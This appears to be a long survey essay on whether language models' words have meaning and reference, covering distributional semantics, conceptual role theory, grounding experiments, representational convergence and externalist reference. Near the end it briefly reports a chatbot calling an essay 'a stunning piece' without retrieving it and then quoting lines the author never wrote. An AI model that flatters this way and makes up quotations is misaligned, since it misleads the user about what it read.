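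Real tables have thousands of columns, mostly filled with zeros. Latent semantic analysis, a method from around 1990, compresses such a table to a few hundred columns, which groups words from related contexts even if the contexts aren't identical. Word2vec, released in 2013, doesn't need the table. It gives each word random numbers, then adjusts them until they are good at predicting which words occur nearby. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar lists of numbers, called embeddings.

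The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science plots 569 nouns by their embeddings. Words for people, animals and foods occupy different regions, and "mayonnaise" is closer to "ketchup" and "mustard" than to "jam". Distances between embeddings also predict some human behaviour, such as responding faster to "doctor" just after reading "hospital".

Word2vec gives "mouse" a single vector, whether the mouse eats cheese or plugs into a computer. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, also starts from a fixed embedding for each token but then revises it in every layer. In simplified form, the main step is

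hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ.

Here hᵢ is the vector at position i in the text, and the sum runs over the positions it can draw on. The matrix V, learned in training, determines what information passes between positions, and the weights aᵢⱼ, computed afresh for each text, determine how much position i takes from position j. This is how the vector at "bat" can lose its animal features when "baseball" came earlier. The models behind most chatbots draw only on earlier positions, so in "The mouse broke" the vector at "mouse" stays ambiguous, and the model has to combine the two words at "broke".

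*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts transformers as distributional because they still learn from how people use words in text, although some people object that they do much more than count neighbours. The Primer is right about where the information comes from, but predicting text requires more of that information than a table of neighbour counts keeps. To continue "He never fed the dog, so it was always" with "hungry", a model has to treat "never" differently from "always". A transformer can therefore recover much of the grammar that the table loses, but if it learned only from text, it still had only words to learn from.

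### Conceptual role semantics

The correlation Harris describes between meaning and distribution is compatible with almost any view of what meaning is, because two things can correlate without being the same, as tree rings and rainfall do. In *The distributional hypothesis*, Sahlgren makes the much stronger claim that distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning. But this claim rests on the assumptions of the distributional approach, including the structuralist view that meaning lies in the differences between elements of a language, so someone who rejects that view has no reason to accept the claim.

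Conceptual role semantics offers a reason to think that meaning comes from relations. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes it as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in an agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decisions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept "vixen" means being ready to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. The theory explains how someone can believe that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does. Both terms refer to the same substance, but the person draws different inferences from them.

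This view of meaning works especially well for words that people learn together. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "acceleration" together by solving problems with f = m · a, and Block points out that nobody can define such terms without using others from the same group. It also works well for logical words. Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers A from "A and B", seems to understand all there is to understand about "and".

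A conceptual role, unlike a distribution, belongs to states inside a thinker, and it includes what those states would do in situations that never arise. Words in a corpus have a distribution, but no inference takes place in a corpus, so the table of dogs and cars contains no conceptual roles. A language model might have them if its internal states affect one another in the way that concepts do.

### Words with nothing to refer to

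Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models probably have some of this structure. They read the octopus story as assuming that reference determines meaning, and reply that some words and phrases have meaning without referring to anything. "Justice" and "wit" have no discernible referent. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", though the first doesn't exist and the second can't. They can even reason that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, because it is a grand part of the city. Van Duijn and colleagues, restating the argument, add "prime number" and "quark", which nobody has grounded directly in perception.

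The problem also arises for ordinary things. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones instead of paper. Nobody has thought of all the possible stamps, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the set of things the word applies to can't determine the concept. Possible stamps share a role. Roughly, you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with a credit card.

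"Perpetual motion machine" shows that a phrase can have meaning without a referent. Physicists think that quarks exist, so "quark" shows instead that people can understand a word for something they could never perceive. Neither example shows that a whole vocabulary could have meaning with no connection to the world. "Aphid-sized accordion" gets its meaning from "aphid" and "accordion", much as Harnad's learner gets "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". Physicists connect "quark" with what their detectors record. Someone who thinks that some core of the vocabulary needs grounding can therefore accept all of these examples. So can Bender and Koller, who define meaning through communicative intent, since a speaker can intend to say something about justice.

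Piantadosi and Hill's conclusion is more modest than their title. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others. "Water" meant something before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and chemistry then added to the word's role. In the same way, they say, the octopus lacks some parts of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but has others. On this view, meaning comes in degrees, and a text-only model has some of it.

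They argue that a learner may be able to work back from text to conceptual roles because human concepts produced the text, much as astronomers worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also borrow a mathematical result, that a record of one changing quantity can sometimes reveal a system with several. For example, you can work out a swinging pendulum's speed from successive readings of its position. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It had never been given a zinc ion, but it often arranges a protein's side chains around exactly the spot where one belongs.

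None of this guarantees that the method works for language, and Piantadosi and Hill say that the question is empirical. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) offers some support. It uses descriptions to derive representations of concepts from a model, and finds that the relations among them approximate those in human meaning, although the match could be better in real-world grounding and abstract reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that the theory applies at all, because the processing inside a model doesn't resemble what conceptual role semantics describes. That doubt is reasonable, because two systems can treat the same concepts as similar and still reason with them differently, so similarity is only indirect evidence about inference.

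### Do the relations ever leave language?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to conceptual role semantics for decades. Block reports one of his complaints, about a version of the theory that described meaning in terms of computer searches. Fodor said this was like taking the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" to be directions for looking the sentence up in the New York Public Library. Anyone who followed the directions would find more words, not Napoleon. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore use "Old Testament" for the view that meaning depends on relations to the world and "New Testament" for the view that it depends on a role in language.

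Block replies that a role is what a word or thought does, not another word, and that this may be at least part of its meaning. He also replies that roles can extend beyond the head. On a "long-arm" version of the theory, the role of "dog" includes seeing a dog and thinking "dog", or hearing someone shout it and stepping back. A two-factor version keeps the role inside the head and adds reference as a separate, external component. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" then have the same external component but different roles.

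The first reply is easier to use for a text-only model. Such a model has no perceptions or movements to extend its roles, so it has at most the internal part, unless its words get their reference in some other way. Floridi and colleagues think even this concedes too much. They argue that human conceptual roles rest on sensorimotor experience and social norms, so a model that reproduces their pattern has only "shadows" of meaningful language.

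How much is missing surely depends on the word. For "and", the internal part may be all there is. Even *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that conceptual role semantics fits logical words most naturally, since they don't refer to things in the world. It fits "prime number" nearly as well. Much more is missing for "dog", though a system that also takes in photographs has some of the "long-arm" role that connects the word to the world. Whether the internal pattern alone could settle that "dog" stands for dogs is a further question, since the same pattern might fit other things equally well.

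### Two speakers never share every relation

Another objection would apply even if models could see and touch things. If a word's meaning depends on all the inferences a person draws from it, then people with different beliefs mean different things by it. A zookeeper and a child believe different things about penguins, so they mean different things by "penguin" and by every word connected with it. It seems to follow that they can't communicate, and that the zookeeper can't go on meaning the same thing after learning something new.

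One possible solution is to say that only some inferences fix a word's meaning. The inference that a vixen is female would count, but the inference that it raids henhouses would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* describes how hard it has been to find a principled way to distinguish the two kinds.

Block suggests that people need only similar meanings, not identical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is circular. We would measure how similar two people's concepts are by counting the inferences they share, but we can't tell whether they share an inference unless we already know that its concepts are the same for both of them.

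Embeddings offer a partial answer to this. One can list how similar "dog" is to "cat", "car" and a thousand other words in each of two models, then compare the lists. The entries are matched by spelling, so nobody has to judge beforehand that the models' concepts are the same. The comparison can still go wrong, because the models may have learned "football" from texts from different countries, where the word refers to different sports.

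Evidence also suggests that people manage with less agreement about meaning than the objection implies. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people for common nouns such as "penguin". The participants assumed that others shared their meaning. If people's concepts differ this much, a difference between a model's concept of a penguin and yours doesn't by itself show that the model lacks one. The size and kind of the difference matter more, and a concept learned without ever seeing a penguin may differ from yours in a way that no two sighted people's concepts do.

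### Use between people and use in a corpus

Researchers often trace distributional semantics to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the approach's central tenet, and Firth quotes a similar remark just before his own motto. But Wittgenstein was thinking of what people do with words in shared activities, which he called language-games. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) stresses that these games make sense only within a "form of life", the common background of human activities and responses. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) accepts that patterns of use reflect the world, but says we cannot extract meaning from a formal record of them, just as we cannot extract it from a snapshot of a human body.

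Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, give an example of what a corpus can leave out. Someone carrying a heavy load walks up to a door, looks at you and calls "Door!" If you answer "Yes, it is", you know the word but have missed how the speaker is using it. They take this to show that understanding comes in several kinds, and that the goal for language models is the structural kind, which concerns how words combine and replace one another. A follower of Wittgenstein could say that the load, the door and your opening it are all part of the word's use, and that the surrounding words in a text record only some of that use.

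The best reply is that the trace can be very detailed. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, agrees that meaning is use in a community, governed by norms about what is correct. He argues that people who follow these norms leave patterns in what they write, and that a model can infer the norms from those patterns. For example, a reader can learn a good deal about promising from stories in which people say "I promise", break their word and are criticised for it. On this view there is no limit in principle to how well a model can use language, and Gubelmann takes the success of models since ChatGPT as evidence for the view.

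That success counts against the prediction that models would fail for lack of contact with the things words refer to. It is weaker evidence that models have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense, because knowing the norms of a practice is different from being bound by them. When a chatbot writes "I promise", it uses the words correctly, but it isn't clear that anyone has made a commitment. But a historian can know what a challenge to a duel means without ever having fought one. The historian has taken part in many other human practices, and the main disagreement is over how much that background contributes to understanding the challenge.

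### Context and co-text

The word "context" causes part of the confusion. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt uses "co-text" for the text around a word and "context" for everything that bears on its interpretation, including the situation, the people and what they are trying to do. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and the sentences around it may not show which. A model's "context window" is the stretch of text it can process at once, so in Durt's terms it contains co-text. A company that says its model "understands context" may mean only that the model can process a long text.

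Durt uses the distinction against an argument by the computer scientist Christopher Manning. In Manning's example, someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows part of what the word means. Manning infers that meaning can come from connections between words, and that models therefore learn meanings. Durt answers that the description helps a person who already understands "Indian" and "oboe", whereas a model has only more connections between words. This reply makes the same point as Harnad's dictionary argument and has the same weakness. It shows that a learner needs some way to begin understanding words, but assumes without proof that a large enough body of connections can't provide one.

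Durt thinks it more useful to ask how far co-text can make up for missing context. He answers that it can do so to a remarkable extent, because the patterns come from people who were using language in real situations. He also says that cameras and motors would give a model only more co-text. That seems too strong, since a camera's signal, like an error message an agent receives, depends on the current state of the world.

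In the case of the table that was too long, the co-text was the uploaded report and the user's two sentences. The context included the single sheet of paper that the user had in mind. If the user had added "It has to fit on one page", the missing context would have become co-text, and the chatbot could have used it. People often leave such sentences out because a colleague at the next desk wouldn't need them.

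## Whether patterns in text can fix what words stand for

Suppose we take the small table that counted how often "dog", "cat" and "car" occur near "fed", "parked" and "slept", and replace every word in it, and in the texts behind it, with a nonsense string, so that "dog" becomes "blick", "cat" becomes "dax" and "car" becomes "wug". The counts and similarities don't change, and the cosine for "blick" and "dax" is still about 0.98. Someone who studied the new table could learn that blicks are more like daxes than like wugs, but not that blicks are dogs.

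A language model starts out in this position because developers assign arbitrary numbers to its tokens. The relabelling problem is to explain what connects the pattern it learns to dogs, cats and cars rather than to other things related to one another in the same way.

The problem is easier if we already have the things and only have to work out which word stands for which. Let f assign a thing to each word so that the relations among the words match the relations among the things. If a way g of swapping the things preserves all their relations, then assigning g(f(w)) to each word w fits just as well. Text can therefore fix what the words stand for only if no such swap exists. "Left" and "right" would be interchangeable if the world were its own mirror image, but most people write with their right hand and the heart sits slightly to the left, so swapping the two meanings makes many ordinary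 sentences false. The more a body of text describes, the fewer swaps are possible.

Using only patterns in text to work out what words stand for is much harder if nobody supplies the things they could stand for. A copy of our world that reproduced every relation, perhaps built from numbers in a computer's memory, would fit a complete description of our world as well as our world does. More text wouldn't help, because the copy could include whatever the new text described.

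### What a learner can get from equalities

Bender and Koller conceded that a learner might pick up the meaning of Java from unit tests. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could in principle learn from such tests. They define an assertion as a statement that two expressions have the same value. Programmers usually write assertions that are true, so a large collection of code contains evidence about which expressions are equal. English has similar statements, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns."

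Merrill and colleagues make a generous assumption. Their learner doesn't have to find assertions in a corpus, but can ask about any two expressions e and e′ in any surrounding text κ, and always gets the right answer:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in context κ. The learner may ask any finite number of questions about an expression before producing a representation, μ(e). A separate procedure, δ, must then use two representations to decide whether the expressions have the same value in a given context, without further questions. If δ is right for every pair of expressions in every context where both make sense, the learner has emulated the language.

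Emulation is always possible for a language with strong transparency, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one has the same value as the target, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the list becomes the target's representation.

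In a toy language with the four characters 1, 2, 3 and +, the learner lists the strings from shortest to longest, starting with the empty string at position 0. To represent "1+2", the learner tries the empty string, "1" and "2" before reaching "3", which is equal. So "1+2" gets the number 3, and so does "2+1". No string of one or two characters equals "2+2", because the two-character strings are either too large, like "11" and "12", or aren't sums. The first match is "1+3", at position 35, so "2+2" gets 35. "3+1" also gets 35, so δ only has to check whether two position numbers are the same.

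The learner now knows exactly which sums are equal, but nothing about 35 connects it to four. Suppose that "1" in this language stands for ten, "2" for twenty and "3" for thirty. Every question would have had the same answer, and the learner would have built the same representations. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that if the meaning of an expression is the real object it refers to, an ungrounded system lacks meaning. They ask instead whether such a system could at least behave as if it had meaning, which Bender and Koller also denied.

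Even emulation is impossible for some languages without strong transparency. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of Python-based languages that differ only in the value of a secret number M. Some programs in these languages define a function, leq(), that returns True if a number n is less than M, where n varies from program to program. To emulate the language, the learner has to represent "leq()" and "True" so that δ can determine, for any n, whether they are equal.

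Suppose M is infinite, so that the answer is always yes. The learner tries various values of n, gets a yes each time, and must eventually stop. Say the largest value it tried was a million. If M had been 1,000,001 instead, the learner would have got the same answers, stopped at the same point and produced the same representations. But when n is 1,000,001, leq() is True in the first language and False in the second. Since δ receives the same representations in both cases, it must be wrong about one of them. The same argument applies whatever the largest value tried, so no procedure that always stops can emulate every language in the family, and in this sense emulation is uncomputable.

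The proof is sound, but it has less bearing on language models than the word "uncomputable" suggests. It requires the learner to be right for every n, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if nobody ever used a number above a million, the learner could find M with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Without that limit, a person who could only ask these questions would fail too, and being able to see wouldn't help, because M isn't visible. The learner fails because no finite set of answers rules out all the alternatives, which is also true of much that people learn successfully. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect English to be harder. In their model, the value of an expression depends only on the words around it, so "the dog" couldn't refer to one dog in my kitchen and another in yours.

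### What trained models learn from equalities

A theorem about an ideal learner doesn't say what ordinary training achieves. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained small models on an artificial language of logical formulas, built from T (true), F (false) and the symbols for "and", "or" and "not". The training text consisted of about 819 million equations between formulas of equal value, such as

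(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F).

T and F never appeared alone on one side of an equation, so no line stated outright that a formula was true. Wu and colleagues trained one model in the style of GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and one in the style of RoBERTa, which fills in blanks. They then tested the models on unseen formulas in two ways. They used a probe to predict from a model's internal states whether two formulas had the same value, and they checked directly whether the model gave T or F the higher probability in a position where only one was correct.

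They also made a version of the language without strong transparency. Its formulas look the same, but (¬T) turns every T in the expression joined to it into an F. Guessing would score about 50% on every test.

| Model and test | Transparent language | Context-dependent language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2 style, direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa style, probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
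| RoBERTa style, direct test | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Wu and colleagues present the direct test as a reply to Bender and Koller, who had argued that simple sums were beyond any model trained only on text. The reply is good for this language. The task was harder without transparency, as the theory would suggest, but the GPT-2-style model still did far better than chance. On the transparent language, the RoBERTa-style model could evaluate formulas even though a simple probe found nothing in its internal states, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

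For the equals sign, the probe stayed at chance with only equations of the form a = b, and adding the reversed equations, b = a, made no difference. Adding trivial equations such as a = a raised the score to 92.7%, and adding both kinds raised it to 98.8%. People seldom write that a thing is identical to itself, so this result raises some doubt about how easily a model could learn equality from ordinary prose.

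The logic language also allows an exact relabelling. If we read "T" as false, "F" as true, "∧" as "or" and "∨" as "and", every correct equation remains correct. In the example above, the left side becomes "false or true" and the right side "true and true", which are still equal. The direct test can't separate the two readings either, because the right answer is the same symbol under both. So the model's 97% score shows that it had learned how the symbols relate to each other, but nothing in its training could make "T" stand for true rather than false.

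For English, Wu and colleagues used sentences in which replacing one name for a thing with another can change the meaning. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. But a woman may want to meet her neighbour Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she doesn't know they are the same person. When each test sentence contained both a verb like "speaks" and a verb like "wants", so that a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting "wants", probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large scored 50.4% and 51.0%. Both models date from 2018 or 2019, and the warning about probes applies here too, so these scores are poor evidence about the models people use now.

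### Programs, grids and a few known words

Jin and Rinard (2023) came closer to the Java case in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a language model on generated programs, probed its internal states for what the programs do, and found that the model had developed representations of this.

Bender and Koller defined a program's meaning as a function from inputs to outputs, so a model that really learns what programs do has arguably learned all of their meaning. It doesn't matter whether the model stores a robot's position as a coordinate or in its own encoding, as long as the stored positions change in the right way. The harder relabelling problem doesn't arise for programs, since there is nothing beyond the structure for the model to miss. English is different because "dog" stands for actual animals, and even a perfect copy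 of the relations among dogs would leave out the animals themselves.

The relations between words can also make a small amount of outside information more useful. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models small grid worlds written out as text, together with direction words such as "left". After seeing a few examples, the models could correctly apply the remaining direction words in the grid. They failed in scrambled worlds, where the words no longer had their usual relations to one another. If the models had been learning each word from the examples alone, scrambling should have mattered much less. They seem to have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and to have needed the examples only to match those relations to the grid.

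*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a similar result with pictures, from a study of word learning by Aho and colleagues. Their program started with a small set of words, each paired with the correct picture. Given two new words and two new pictures, it chose the pairing that best preserved the similarities to the words already paired. It was right about 80% of the time when it started with 21 words and about 90% when it started with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Harnad's learner works out "zebra" in much the same way. Both need some words that are already linked to what they stand for, but that starting set can be small.

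### Matching words and pictures with no captions

In Bender and Koller's photograph case, the model gets English text and a pile of photographs, with nothing to link them. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether the structure within text and within images is enough to match them.

They took a set of categories and computed an average image embedding and an average text embedding for each. Let X_ij be the similarity between image categories i and j, and Y_ij the similarity between text categories i and j. The program looks for the pairing π that makes the total mismatch

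Σ l(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j))

as small as possible, where l measures how far two similarities differ. At no point does it compare a picture directly with a word. It only compares the relations among the pictures with the relations among the words.

With only "cat", "dog" and "airplane", this matching would be close to hopeless. The airplane stands out, but if cats and dogs are equally unlike airplanes, the match is just as good with the two swapped. A fourth category such as "tiger", which is more like a cat than a dog, would distinguish them. With ten categories there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to try them all. DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without text, gave the best results, with 80% of categories matched correctly on one standard set of ten and 100% on another, compared with 10% for random pairing.

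These results are striking for a task with no captions, but they concern broad categories into which somebody had already sorted the photographs. When Schnaus and colleagues had the computer sort the images too, by grouping similar ones, their best system labelled 51.1% of them correctly. Matching larger sets worked mainly below 40 categories, and only on subsets the researchers had chosen because the images and words were known to agree well. Choosing those subsets required knowing the right pairing in advance. They also say symmetry remains an obstacle, because several pairings can fit equally well, and they expect abstract ideas such as freedom of speech to be hard to match because they have no clear counterpart in pictures.

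Text embeddings match one another more easily. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without ever seeing the same passage embedded by both. It trains on a million passages for each model. The training makes translated embeddings hard to tell from real ones, keeps the similarities between passages, and ensures that translating there and back approximately returns the original. In tests with 8,192 candidates at a time, the translation landed nearest to the correct one in between 82% and 100% of cases, depending on the models. Some of the 100% scores are less impressive because certain pairs of models built on the same base network were already so alike that matching worked perfectly without translation.

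Scores dropped to between 0% and 72% when one of the two models was CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text. Medical records were also much harder than the encyclopaedia passages used in training, and some pairs of models scored as low as 1%. Jha and colleagues regard their results as evidence for a universal structure of meaning. The experiment does show that the structure of English text is so uneven that two models can usually be lined up in only one good way. But all of these tests, even those with CLIP, compared only embeddings of text, so the scores don't show that text lines up with the visible world.

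A successful match between words and pictures shows that their structures agree, and that few if any other pairings would fit as well. This counts against Bender and Koller's claim that the text contributes nothing towards the link. It doesn't show that the text model's words were already about the things in the pictures, because the researchers supplied the pictures and the program only found the best pairing. Had they supplied ten groups of something else with the same similarities, the program would have matched the words to those just as well. So these experiments make progress on the easier relabelling problem, where the things are given, but not on the harder one.

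Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index number in a community's shared codebook. On their account, text contains the index numbers and the relations among them, while the content of each entry comes from the senses of whoever uses the book. The comparison describes a match well, since a match connects some of the index numbers to content that a second system got elsewhere.

### Do models converge on the same picture of the world?

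In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that networks trained on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". It predicts that blind matching will get easier as models improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts correspond to the shadows.

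The supporting argument treats the world as a series of events, each of which has exactly one picture and exactly one description. For events a and b, the quantity

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Since pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, a table of these values would be the same for both. Some common training methods push the similarity between two embeddings towards the corresponding entry in the table. Given enough data and a large enough network, an image model and a text model would then arrive at the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. But a table of PMI values doesn't name any of the events in it. Even if the argument is right, it explains why the two structures agree and not why either is about this world.

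Huh and colleagues took their evidence from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each item, they listed the 10 items with the most similar images, using a vision model, and the 10 with the most similar captions, using a language model. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. They found that stronger language models agreed better with vision models.

Three papers from 2026 dispute what such scores mean. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions in the embeddings, even when the embeddings are random numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, and deeper networks offer more chances for a high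 score by coincidence. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, repeat the calculation many times, and count only the similarity that exceeds what shuffling produces.

After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared. With linear CKA, a popular measure of overall structure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's strength fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while with shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

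In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question the shared neighbours too. On the original 1,024 items, one image model and one language model had a score of 0.135, meaning they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so the drop isn't just a side effect of searching a bigger collection.

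Agreement is higher in a small collection because there are few alternatives. If the collection has only one other photograph of a car, that car will be the nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible. If the number of neighbours compared grows with the collection, so that it always covers the nearest 1% of items, agreement holds steady. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, and recent language models didn't continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Scores fell again when the experiments dropped the assumption of one picture per description,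 which real images and captions rarely satisfy, though the researchers attribute this partly to the measure.

Gröger and colleagues had concluded that models converge on local structure but not on overall structure. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They connect all the items in each space into a single network, using the shortest possible links and no loops, and count how many links the two networks share. Stronger models agreed better on this overall measure too, even after correction for chance. Agreement weakened when a shared link counted only if its length was also similar in both spaces. The researchers conclude that models converge on which things are related, both nearby and overall, but much less on how far apart those things are.

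Blind matching depends on distances as well as neighbours, so these criticisms help explain why it works for ten broad categories and struggles with a hundred narrow ones. They don't show that text gets the details wrong. The make of a car and the angle of a photograph are both real features of the world, and a language model that groups cars by make has learned something true about them. But it doesn't arrange cars in the way needed to match a picture of a particular car to its caption among millions.

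### Structure with the right history

Ramidi and Scharp accept what they call the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, that embeddings from text, images, sound and brain recordings share a structure, but they reject the Platonic reading of it. The word "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, even though dragons do not exist. Shared structure can therefore come from shared human habits as well as from the world. They also warn that the shared structure may partly reflect the methods used to make embeddings, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth, since all the data come from people and their surroundings.

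Their explanation is causal. Mountains and trails occur together in people's experience, so people write about them together and photograph them together, and the same pattern appears in both text and photographs. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that words get their meaning from having the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way, and that this could solve the symbol grounding problem.

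They apply the idea to Bender and Koller's octopus. With a camera, the octopus can build embeddings of what it sees, try different ways of aligning them with the islanders' messages, and so work out what some of the words refer to. It could then use the same alignment to form an image of a coconut, which it has never seen. The 2026 results suggest that this would be much harder for coconuts than for broad categories. The camera also gives the octopus a source of information besides the messages, and the alignment helps only if the octopus's images are already images of something.

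The part about causes matters more for the original octopus. If it tapped two cables, one carrying talk about coconuts and the other carrying talk about a different fruit on a distant island, and the messages followed exactly the same patterns, it would form the same internal states from either cable. If the words it learned from one are about coconuts and those it learned from the other are not, the difference must come from what the islanders were talking about when they sent the messages, since the patterns are identical.

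## Reference: whether a model's words are about things in the world

If the octopus's words could be about coconuts or another fruit, depending only on which cable it tapped, then what a word refers to depends partly on something outside whoever uses it. Philosophers call this view externalism. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed it in the 1970s to explain how people talk, and the main arguments that a model's words refer to things in the world now draw on it.

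### Referring to what you couldn't pick out

On an older view, which Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, each name is associated with a description and refers to whatever fits it. "Barack Obama" might be associated with "the US president elected in 2008". On this view, anyone who uses a name must know enough to single out its bearer, so the octopus couldn't refer to a coconut, because it couldn't pick one out from a row of objects.

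In Putnam's counterexample, many people know that elms and beeches are trees but can't tell them apart, so any description they have in mind fits both. Yet if such a person points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have made a mistake, which is possible only if "beech" already refers to beeches when they say it. Putnam's explanation is partly that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever the experts use it for.

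He also imagined a Twin Earth, exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, an English speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have believed the same things about "water". But their words would still have referred to different liquids, because each community had always used the word for the liquid around it.

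Kripke's theory deals mainly with names. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to Feynman even if they know only that he is a famous physicist and can't tell him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. The first speakers must fix the name's reference, either by naming the bearer in his presence or by picking him out with a description, and later speakers inherit it.

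Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, add an example that applies easily to machines. Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts it to a friend. The text is about Peano, and it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. If a name referred to whoever fit the speaker's description, the text would be about Gödel and true, since the only substantial description Luke has fits Gödel.

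A word can refer to one thing while the person using it is talking about another. Suppose you mistake a stranger across the street for your neighbour Anna and say, "Anna has a new coat." The name refers to Anna, but you are talking about the stranger. Kripke called the first semantic reference and the second speaker's reference. When a chatbot's reply contains the name "Peano", "the output refers" means that the name stands for Peano, while "the model refers" means that the model uses the name to talk about him. Mandelkern and Linzen address only whether the output refers, which is also the question that matters to somebody checking a reply for errors.

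Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, show that much of our criticism of chatbots depends on their words referring to things in the world. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays, and it called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. It later quoted lines she hadn't written. We can call the quotations fabricated only if the reply was about her essay.

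### Inheriting a name

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they refer to, but they argue that a model's training text is more than an arrangement of symbols. The people who wrote "Peano" in that text got the name through a chain of earlier uses going back to Peano. On the externalist view, this history determines what the name refers to, whether or not the name's user knows anything about that history.

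Suppose a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces it. The model has never met Peano, has no true beliefs about him and couldn't pick him out, but the same was true of Luke, and his use of the name still referred to Peano. So these facts can't be what prevents the model's use from referring. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, though they say that chatbots look closer to Luke than to a natural process that happens to produce letters, because chatbots use language in fairly ordinary ways.

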